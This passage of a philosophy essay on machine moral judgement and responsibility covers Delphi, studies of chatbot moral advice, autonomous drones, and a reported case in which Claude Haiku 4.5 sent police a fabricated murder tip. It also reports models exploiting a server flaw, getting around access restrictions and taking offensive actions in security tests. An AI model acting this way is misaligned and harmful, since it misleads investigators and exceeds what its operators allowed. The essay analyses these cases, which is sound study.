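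Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, and does not expect robots to be perfect in war. He relies on a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's office about American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half of each group (47% of soldiers and 38% of marines) thought that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. When the survey asked about reporting a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 60% of marines and 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

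A robot need not feel anger or fear. It also need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target when a frightened soldier would shoot first. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to make new information fit what they already expect, which he thinks helps explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could have better sensors than a soldier, combine information from more sources before firing, and report any crimes it observed. Its presence alone might make the soldiers around it behave better.

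Some of these reasons are stronger than others. An army can already choose to sacrifice a robot rather than let it fire at an uncertain target, but better recognition of civilians is only a prediction. The survey shows how much room for improvement there is, but Arkin has no record of robots in combat to compare it with.

A robot without emotions would also lack a human soldier's reluctance to kill. Arkin cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the opportunity. He takes this as a sign of how hard it is to train people to fight, but reluctance to kill also protects people, including some whom a soldier has orders to shoot.

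Arkin's robot is safer than Sparrow's in one respect. It has nothing like a desire for revenge, because it has so few motives of its own to base decisions on. Arkin accepts that the project could fail, and has said he would not be averse to a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian casualties.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The governor can apply only the rules that somebody has given it. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think that this is a limit no programmer can overcome. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), sets out their argument:

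1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a complete list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise goes back to John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement involves general principles at all, holding that people respond to the particular features of each case. Other philosophers accept moral principles but hold that people need judgement to apply them, which adding more principles would not supply.

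In another of the governor's demonstrations, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. This may well be the right result, but many people would object to the attack because the soldiers were burying someone. If they had held the funeral in an open field, the rule about cultural property would not have applied. A programmer could add a rule about funerals, but an enemy commander might then stage a funeral to move weapons, and the rule would need an exception. McDowell claims that this process of adding rules and exceptions never ends.

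Arkin could reply that his robot only has to obey the laws of war, which lawyers have already written down, not master all of morality. But Schieman argues in *LAWS and the Law* that obeying written laws is harder than it looks, because the rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. For example, the rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians in relation to the expected military advantage, but the law gives no figure for "excessive". Arkin's prototype uses a table instead, which someone had to fill in using moral judgement.

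The first premise is weaker because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a programmer does not have to list the principles. A machine-learning system can infer patterns from a large set of examples, and engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain without knowing which principles it follows. Purves and his co-authors cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions could never reproduce people's intuitive knowledge. His argument is a reason to doubt the governor, but it does not show what a system that learns from examples can do.

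Someone could also accept the whole argument and still prefer the machine. Purves and his co-authors distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in moral judgement, and mistakes in carrying out a decision. A machine might make more moral mistakes than a soldier but fewer of the other two kinds. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound judgement who is slow and picks a wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks a wrong one 5% of the time. If those figures were real, insisting on the soldier would lead to more innocent deaths. Purves and his co-authors concede some of this and rely instead on a different objection, that combatants must act for the right reasons.

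### Delphi and the verdicts of the crowd

Liwei Jiang and colleagues built Delphi to learn moral judgement from examples, and the Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021. A user could type in almost any act and receive a verdict. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Delphi worked and argues that nobody should build such systems.

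The developers combined five existing collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of short descriptions of situations, each paired with a person's response. The responses came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Much of the source text came from Reddit, particularly the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

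Training on such pairs makes the human response more probable as the model's output. The usual method is to minimise

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ),

where sₙ is a situation, jₙ is the response a person gave to it, and p is the probability that the model assigns to that response. If the model gives the human response a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gives it only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Over many examples the model learns to produce what the workers would probably have written, and nobody has to supply a complete set of principles.

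This made Delphi sensitive to context in a way the governor is not. Its verdict on killing a bear was "It's wrong", but killing a bear to save your child was "okay", and killing one to please your child was "bad". Exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was still wrong. Ignoring a phone call from your boss was bad, including on workdays, but justifiable if you were in a meeting. Discover reported Delphi's overall accuracy in the headline *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*.

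Delphi had trouble with acts that might be illegal. Its developers gave the example of running a red light, for which being in a hurry should never be an excuse. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website could also easily get racist and sexist verdicts, and some that favoured genocide. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required users to tick three boxes before asking anything.

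The 90% figure measures only how well Delphi predicted people's responses. As Talat and colleagues put it, even a perfect model of this kind could at most give the result of polling the population that supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. In the collections that report the workers' backgrounds, most workers were white and American.

Many of Delphi's responses were not about morality. It labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sound medical advice. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both for Mormons and for pregnant women, although one is a religious rule and the other a matter of health. The word "should" makes such confusions easy because a question like "Should I do my homework?" may be about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules require.

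Talat and colleagues' main objection is that a majority can be wrong about morality, so it would apply even if Delphi predicted everyone's verdicts correctly. They think it is a mistake to treat morality like a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the truth. A scale can check the ox's weight, but nothing similar can correct a majority's moral views. They mention prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on verdicts collected there could learn the prejudice and present it as common sense. One trained the same way in a slave-owning society could have learned that slavery was acceptable.

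Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people believe without taking a position on whether they are right. Talat and colleagues replied that any system that issues moral verdicts is prescriptive. This seems right about Delphi as it was released, because it answered "It's wrong" rather than "most of the people we asked would call this wrong". The second answer would have been closer to an opinion poll, and users could have decided what to make of the majority's view.

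It is less clear that learning from other people's verdicts is a defect in itself. Children do much the same, but they can also argue, which allows some of them to grow up to reject what they were taught. A child who has learned that cruelty is wrong can ask why that rule does not apply to the Roma family next door. Talat and colleagues hold that ethics develops through such disputes, in which people must be able to challenge a verdict and see the norm behind it. Delphi gave no justifications for its verdicts, so a user who disagreed had no reasons to dispute. The user could not question the workers who had supplied the examples either, because none of them had made the judgement or knew about it.

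### Chatbots as moral advisers

Unlike Delphi, a general language model gives reasons when asked why an act is wrong, and it will discuss objections to them. The reasons often sound good. In one study, people rated a language model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than a professional ethicist's. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maximilian Maier, a psychologist at University College London, mentions this study as a warning that advice can seem compelling without being sound.

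One way to examine moral reasoning more closely is to grade its parts separately. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave 12 published moral scenarios to six models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, assign them weights adding up to 100, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions about three scenarios each, and the researchers selected the best human answer to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared answers two at a time and said which was better in each respect.

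The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank chess players from their game results. It gives each contestant a score, and the human answers had a score of zero. A model with a score of β should beat the human answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). A score of 0.33, the highest in the experiment, corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. The table converts the other significant scores in the same way.

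| What people compared | Models rated better than the human answers, with expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| Picking out relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek V3 54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% |
| Weighting the features | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% |
| Giving reasons for them | GPT-4o 54% |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 55% |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3 55%, Llama 3.3 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 54% |

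No model did significantly worse than the human answers in any respect. The advantages were small, however, even though the people who wrote the human answers had no training in philosophy. (They also had some help, because the researchers had discarded the weaker ones.)

Kilov and colleagues saw two problems with their own experiment. The models' training data might have included the published scenarios. The scenarios also left out irrelevant details, so their writers had already done much of the moral reasoning by deciding what was relevant. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street, by contrast, has to notice that the injury matters and that the day of the week does not.

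For a second experiment they therefore wrote 12 new scenarios that scattered the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and they added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several of the models did significantly worse than humans at identifying what was morally important. So a model's success on tidy scenarios was a poor guide to how it would do when nobody had picked out the relevant facts for it, as nobody ever does for a targeting officer in a war or a nurse on a ward at night.

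### The same question in different words

Rewording a question is another way to test moral advice. Dolan reports four experiments that Vanessa Cheung, Maier and Falk Lieder published in 2025. In the first, four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

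In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people. In the dilemmas, they preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no", whatever the question.

These two biases are easy to confuse, because "no" often means doing nothing. Rewording the question can show which bias an adviser has. Suppose an employee asks, "Should I report my company?" and later, "Should I keep quiet about my company?" An adviser who always favours inaction answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. That may be bad advice, but it is consistent. An adviser who always favours the word "no" answers "no" both times, and so recommends silence the first time and reporting the second.

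Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in this way for a second experiment with 474 new participants. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The same thing happened in a third experiment with everyday problems adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", the forum that supplied much of Delphi's training material. The researchers note that people often prefer inaction too, but the participants did not share the models' preference for "no".

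The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The first had only the initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second had further training to be a good chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the strong biases. Maier concludes that the companies introduced the biases by training models to behave in ways that the companies and their users considered good.

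This finding also casts doubt on the favourable comparisons. A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its answers will learn to produce answers that people rate highly. A study that then asks people to rate its moral advice is partly testing how well that training worked. This doubt applies to the ratings in both the comparison with the ethicist and Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, although asking about five separate skills makes it harder for a chatbot to score well on style alone.

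### Reasoning about morality, or text that resembles it

Kilov and colleagues compare moral reasoning with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger. A moral reasoner must likewise be able to depart from popular opinion when there is good reason to. Mathematicians can check a proof, but ethics has no agreed set of correct answers, so a test of moral reasoning has to examine how coherent a system's verdicts are.

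Fischer and Ravizza's idea of reasons-responsiveness implies that a verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should be able to change when a morally relevant fact does. Delphi met the second requirement in the bear case, where saving a child reversed its verdict. But Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reversed language models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without altering its moral content. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested also failed the first requirement.

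Their failure also suggests that the reasons a chatbot gives may not fully explain its verdict. Suppose it advises the employee not to report the company, because colleagues would lose their jobs. If that reason alone had decided the advice, the advice would have been the same under either wording. When the advice reverses with the wording, something else must have helped to produce it. A more direct test would be to tell the chatbot that nobody's job is at risk and ask again. If its verdict stays the same after every reason it gave has been removed in this way, those reasons do not explain the verdict.

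People would not pass all such tests either. They make up reasons after the fact, and most of them would struggle to state a principle that fits all their verdicts. So an occasional failure does not show that a machine or a person cannot reason about morality. The results about rewording are stronger evidence against the machines, because rewording the same dilemmas affected people much less.

However, the version of Llama without chatbot training did not show the strong biases, so they are not an unavoidable result of learning from text. A different kind of further training might remove them, but the underlying problem might remain. A model could answer consistently because it understood what was at stake for the employee, or because its developers had trained it on thousands of reworded questions. Testing it with more reworded questions would not reveal which. It is harder to prepare a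 model for new scenarios full of irrelevant detail, so the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues is the more informative kind of test.

All these results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which companies have since replaced several times. The biases seem to depend on how a company trains its chatbot, so they may be different in the models people use at the end of 2026. Passing every such test would show only that a model can follow moral reasons, which may or may not be enough to make it responsible for what it does.

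## Could an AI model be responsible for the false murder tip it sent to police?

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast language model from Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police never acted on the tip, but a person who had sent it would still owe somebody an explanation. The incident is therefore a good test of whether a present-day model meets the conditions for moral responsibility.

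### How the model came to send the tip

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages," meaning things a visitor might do there. One page had a tip form. It was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open homicide cases.

The message, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the writer remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It ended by asking the police to get in touch. But the page gave no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

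Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached the centre that vets tips. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The company then shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. (Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding.)

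Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. It describes four categories of behaviour, and the tip falls under "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The others were exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using shortened web addresses to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. It thought the model had only been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone, though it said further analysis might change this view.

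### Who had to answer for it

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and they objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a killing. Their statement made demands only of companies and put no questions to the model. The police wanted Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and technology companies in general to stop their systems from sending false information to the police.

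It was reasonable to blame Anthropic. Its staff had sent a model to random live websites and forbidden it to make purchases, which shows they knew its actions could have real effects. They could have forbidden form submissions too. The police can fairly ask why they did not, and Anthropic can answer. But everyone else depends largely on Anthropic for an account of what the model was doing. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

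So humans can fairly be blamed for failing to forbid form submissions, unlike in Sparrow's case, where no human can fairly be blamed for anything. But inventing a sighting for a murder inquiry is a different wrong. A person who does that is lying, and no Anthropic employee did it. Either the model is responsible for the lie, or it did something that would have been a lie if a person had done it.

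### Did the model choose to send it?

People usually think that responsibility requires some kind of free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that this need not mean anything mysterious, such as the power to override the laws of nature. A judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely wants to know whether he was, for example, sleepwalking. List proposes three conditions, which he applies to people and machines alike:

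- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need to assume it does to explain its behaviour well. He borrows this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but treats a good explanation as evidence that the system really has these capacities, much as successful explanations that use gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

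Another case in Anthropic's report shows how such an explanation works. A different model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. These steps are hard to make sense of without saying that the model wanted to finish the analysis and believed the flaw would help.

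The tip is weaker evidence of beliefs and goals. The model used the street name from the page, so it was responding to what was there. But it also wrote "matching the description" when there was no description, probably because real tips often contain such phrases. This supports the objection that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which produces text that statistically fits its input but has no beliefs. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that a system trained only to predict text might still develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. They think whether a given model has done so is largely an empirical question.

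List spells out causal control with two counterfactual tests. If a mental state controls an action, then

1. without that state, the agent would not have performed the action, and
2. with that state, in similar circumstances, it would have performed the action too.

If the relevant state was the goal of completing an example task, the first test seems to be met, since the model would probably not have sent the tip without that goal. The second is less certain, because one tip does not show what the model would usually do on such a page. Anthropic could find out by running the same model on a copy of the page a thousand times, which nobody could do with a human suspect.

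#### Choosing and sampling

One could object that a language model never chooses anything, because a random draw settles each word. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting called temperature. As it approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

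At a temperature near zero the output is practically fixed in advance, and at a higher one it depends partly on luck, so neither setting looks much like free choice. But the same dilemma arises for people, whose brains also follow the laws of nature, with or without some randomness. List replies that choice belongs to the whole agent and does not have to be visible in its smallest parts. He adds that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey were compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if everything has a prior cause. His own version of compatibilism is more demanding than some, because it requires real alternatives. He thinks an agent can have them when described in terms of its beliefs and goals, even if its hardware is deterministic.

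Random sampling also does not rule out the model's control over its actions. Suppose the model submits the form in 99% of runs when its goal is to complete a task, and in 1% when its goal is only to describe the page. Its goal then largely determines whether it submits the form, and chance changes the outcome only occasionally. If it submitted the form half the time whatever its goal, the tip would be an accident. Because of the sampling, though, a single submission is poor evidence of control.

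Another objection to holding the model responsible is that Anthropic trained it to have whatever goals it has. People do not choose their upbringing either, but a company shapes a model more deliberately and in more detail than parents can shape a child. This is a reason to expect more of the company, but it would excuse the model only if it also excused people whose parents had carefully moulded them.

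List does not try to settle whether any current system has free will, and he allows that free will may come in degrees. A model could meet his three conditions for free will to some degree and still fail the other conditions for responsibility.

### Did it know what it was doing?

If Anthropic is right that the model was only producing example content, the model has something like the excuse of an actor who fires a gun he believes is loaded with blanks. The actor intends to pull the trigger but not to shoot anybody, just as the model would have intended to fill in the form, perhaps without any idea that a detective might read it.

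The model asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty, which fits this reading. A person trying to mislead the police would probably have given a false name or not asked for a reply. The model may have left the fields blank because its instructions forbade it to enter personal data. Its request for a reply that nobody could send suggests that it was imitating a tip without thinking about what a tip is for.

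But an actor should check the gun, just as the doctor in Sripada's example should have checked the chart. The page was about a real killing and asked the public for information. The model's instructions also forbade purchases and new accounts, rules that would have had little point on a mock website. A careful person would at least have wondered whether the form was live. We can expect the same of the model if it was able to wonder about this, but its output doesn't show whether it was.

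In some other incidents, ignorance is a weaker excuse. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A model may not classify an attack as wrong if it takes the test for a simulation. Anthropic therefore edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and gave it to Claude Mythos 5. The model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. We would say that a person who wrote this acknowledgement knew the risk and went ahead. A model's acknowledgement is at least evidence that the information was available when it acted, though text about a risk may have little influence on what a model does next.

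### Would a good reason have stopped it?

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, control over an act depends on whether the process that produced it could have responded to reasons against it. The model responded to some reasons, since it kept personal data out of the form. It would probably also have obeyed a rule from Anthropic against submitting forms. But following instructions is not the same as responding to moral reasons. The tip could waste detectives' time and give a grieving family false hope, and these were moral reasons against sending it whether or not anyone had written a rule.

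The model did not act on these reasons, but it may still have been able to. We blame people for ignoring reasons they could recognise. Fischer and Ravizza are also less strict about acting on reasons than about recognising them. They require only that the same process would have acted on at least one reason to do otherwise. This lets them hold weak-willed people responsible for doing what they know is wrong.

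Researchers could test whether the model recognises moral reasons by putting the same form on a page about a lost umbrella and a page about a murder, then running the model on each a hundred times. If it submitted an invented sighting 90 times on the umbrella page and 5 times on the murder page, it would seem to be responding to what was at stake. Inventing sightings 90 times on each would suggest that it fills in forms whatever the stakes. A third page could warn that false tips had already delayed the murder investigation.

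Evidence from other Claude models is mixed. Anthropic reports that the models tried to stop the task in some of the cybersecurity incidents. In the edited test, Claude Mythos 5 seems to have recognised a reason to stop but not acted on it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, that failure alone would not excuse it if a stronger reason would have stopped it. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a different and smaller model, so these results are weak evidence about whether it could have recognised that a murder inquiry deserved more care.

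### Which Claude would be to blame?

When a person sends a false tip, we know whom to look for, but "Claude Haiku 4.5" could mean at least two things. One is the single run that visited the page in July, with its own instructions and record of what it had done. Another is the model itself, a large file of numbers called weights, which many runs use at the same time. A run does not normally change the weights, so the other runs have no memory of it.

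According to List, free will belongs to the whole choice-making system rather than the computer it runs on, just as we attribute a person's free will to the person rather than the brain. This rules out blaming the server for the false tip, but it doesn't settle whether two runs of the same model are one agent or two.

If the culprit is the run that produced the tip, it had presumably ended weeks before Anthropic found the tip in September. Someone could show the transcript to a new run and ask for its reasons. The new run could suggest why the first one wrote what it did, but it wouldn't remember writing it. In the seventeenth century, John Locke tied responsibility to memory, holding that people are answerable only for acts they can be conscious of having done. By his standard, no later run of the model could answer for the tip.

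However, memory may not be so important. A drunk driver who remembers nothing of the crash is still to blame for it. Someone who thinks an act is attributable to an agent because it shows the agent's values could point to the model's weights, which stay the same from one run to the next. In this respect the model is more constant than any human. If the weights dispose it to invent sightings, every run shares that disposition.

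The problem with this answer is that runs that did nothing would also be to blame. If a thousand runs were active at once and only one landed on the murder page, the others might have done the same thing there, but we do not normally blame people for what they would have done. It would be more natural to treat the model like a company with a thousand branches, which can be at fault for what one branch does without every clerk being at fault.

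Retraining also complicates the question of responsibility. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. A retrained model with different dispositions might be the old model reformed, or a new one that has replaced it. We can usually tell with people, because a reformed offender remembers the offence and can say what changed his mind.

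None of this shows that the run was blameless when it acted. A man who commits a crime and dies a minute later was still responsible for it, although nobody can question him. A lasting identity matters more for whether others can hold an agent responsible afterwards, and it may be one of the easier things to provide. Developers could give an agent a permanent memory, a record of its acts and a name that no copy may share.

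### Can something that feels nothing understand why it was wrong?

The police mentioned grieving families. A language model can write fluently about grief, but many philosophers doubt that anything could understand why grief matters if it had never felt anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can grasp moral reasons.
2. To grasp moral reasons, an agent must know from experience what it is for something to be good or bad for someone.
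3. An agent without consciousness has no experiences.
4. Therefore an agent without consciousness cannot be morally responsible.

Carissa Véliz defended an argument of this kind in 2021, comparing algorithms to zombies, the imaginary beings in philosophy that behave just like people but feel nothing. On her view, only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand what it means to cause them.

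The second premise is the controversial one. People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that hitting someone is wrong, so the premise cannot require experience of the specific harm. But these people have been sad, frightened or lonely, and can draw on those experiences. A better version of the premise requires only that some things have felt good or bad to the agent. Every human being we would consider responsible has had such experiences, so a human counterexample is hard to find. That does not prove the premise, because responsible people can all share a trait, such as having lungs, that responsibility does not require.

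Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. On this view, understanding that grief matters consists in noticing grief without prompting, giving it proper weight, explaining its importance to others, recognising it in unfamiliar situations and acting accordingly. Some functionalists think a machine could do all this without consciousness, which would make the second premise false. Others think consciousness itself consists in how a system is organised, so a machine with the right organisation would be conscious and the argument would not apply to it. Dennett gives this second view some support when he remarks, in a passage List quotes, that human beings are made of trillions of cells, each a mindless little robot.

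Opponents reply that a system could learn to do everything on the functionalist's list by copying people who really understand. A system could also pass the tests of moral reasoning described earlier this way. The functionalist can answer that a copy that never failed, even in situations unlike any it had been trained on, would have to contain something that served the same function as understanding. It would then be unclear what was missing apart from the feeling itself, and the two sides disagree about whether that feeling is necessary.

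For the July tip, the disagreement may not matter much. If Claude Haiku 4.5 has no experiences, Véliz's argument implies that it is not responsible. It also did badly on the functionalist's test, because it treated a murder inquiry as a prompt for sample text. People have lapses too, so this one does not prove that the model lacked understanding, but it gives a functionalist no reason to think the model had any. Anthropic does not treat the question of whether the model has experiences as settled, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes an assessment of the model's potential welfare.

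A third position avoids the question by separating moral agency from responsibility. List reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something could be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, we could call the tip a wrong act by an artificial agent, and correct the agent, without blaming it. This is a convenient way to talk about machines, but a "moral agent" in this weaker sense need not understand moral reasons, and the view doesn't identify anyone who lied.

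### Can blame change it?

Watson and Wallace would ask whether the model could have understood a demand to stop. If someone had interrupted it in July and told it that the form went to real detectives, it would probably have apologised and moved on to another page. A running model can respond to criticism in that limited sense, but the effect normally ends with the run, and the next run starts with the same dispositions.

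Anthropic made a more lasting change by shutting down the test, cutting off internet access and starting to modify the model's training. In doing so, it took what Strawson called the objective attitude towards the model. An employer whose clerk had sent the tip might also change the office rules, but would first ask the clerk to explain, and would expect the conversation itself to make a difference.

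Children learn to take criticism seriously partly through rewards and punishments they do not yet understand, which weakens the contrast. Training might teach a model to do the same, if the model later changed its conduct because it saw that a criticism was right. Being moved by blame also need not involve suffering, as Cogley's proposal for machine guilt shows.

A responsible agent must also be able to recognise unfair blame, not just apologise. Suppose an agent with a permanent memory sends a false tip, and the police complain. It apologises, makes a note and never does it again. Now suppose the police accuse it of a second false tip, which somebody else sent. An agent that understood blame would check its records and deny the charge. If it apologised just as readily, it would be reacting to disapproval rather than to having done something wrong. Fischer and Ravizza's related requirement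 is that responsible agents must have come to see themselves, on the basis of suitable evidence, as fair targets of attitudes like resentment. An agent that accepts every accusation does not meet this requirement, because it has no concept of unfair blame.

### Could people simply decide to treat it as responsible?

Every condition so far concerns something inside the model. Another view is that responsibility is a status that a community grants. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have argued that whether robots deserve moral consideration depends on how people relate to them, not on a list of properties. By the same reasoning, an agent could be responsible if others made demands of it and treated its replies as answers to accept or reject.

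The way people raise children makes this view somewhat plausible. Parents ask a three-year-old why she hit her brother long before she can give a good answer, and being asked helps her learn to give one. If people never ask machines such questions, machines might never develop the habits that would make the questions sensible. On this view, Claude Haiku 4.5 was not responsible for the tip in October 2026, because the police and Anthropic both treated Anthropic as the one that had to answer for it.

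But communities can confer this standing on the wrong things. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children, and the trials did not make the pigs guilty. A pig could not understand the charge or do anything with the verdict. Wallace's point about fairness therefore applies here as well. A more modest version of the view is easier to defend. Some capacities are necessary, but they come in degrees, and a community has to decide how much is enough, as it does when it sets the age at which a child can commit a crime. (Whether the law should treat an AI system as a person is a separate question.)

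### What a future system would need

The views above set different requirements, and some are easier to check than others.

| View | What a system would need | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| List on free will | Goals and beliefs that reliably make the difference to what it does | Change its goal and see whether its conduct changes over many runs |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Regular recognition of moral reasons, some ability to act on them, and a view of itself as a fair target of blame | Change the moral facts of a situation and keep everything else the same |
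| Smith on answerability | Conduct that reflects its own judgements about reasons | Compare the reasons it gives with the facts that actually alter its conduct |
| Strawson and Wallace | The ability to take part in criticism and justification | Criticise it fairly and unfairly, and watch what it does later |
| The consciousness argument | Experiences that feel good or bad | No agreed test |
| Functionalism | States that do the work of moral understanding in unfamiliar situations | Use new situations in which nobody has pointed out what matters |
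| Conferred standing | People who address demands to it and take its answers seriously | Observe how people treat it |

If an agent with a permanent memory passed every test in the table and then sent the police a false tip, the police could ask it why. It might admit that it had noticed the form was live and had sent the tip anyway to finish its task sooner, and its records might confirm this. Smith would have good grounds to call it answerable, and a functionalist would have little reason to excuse it. Someone who accepted the consciousness argument would first want to know whether it had ever felt anything, which none of these tests would show.

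## The objection that no machine should decide to kill, however well it judges

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that his drones had found and killed Russian soldiers without any human taking part in the attack. The test reportedly took place in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software, and struck. At least two soldiers died, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

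The story rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not use weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the trial. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones sent back no video, so nobody can check whether any of the dead were wounded or trying to surrender.

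In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone flew without a link to its operators, failed to clear a building, and exploded near people taking shelter. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that Ukrainian investigators found the object-recognition code in the wreckage, unencrypted and still readable.

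A better drone would have cleared the building, and the three people might have lived. But by Kokhanovskyy's account, no human decided that those particular soldiers should die, and greater accuracy would not change that. Many people think a machine should never make that decision, even if it would decide better than a soldier.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate" in Geneva

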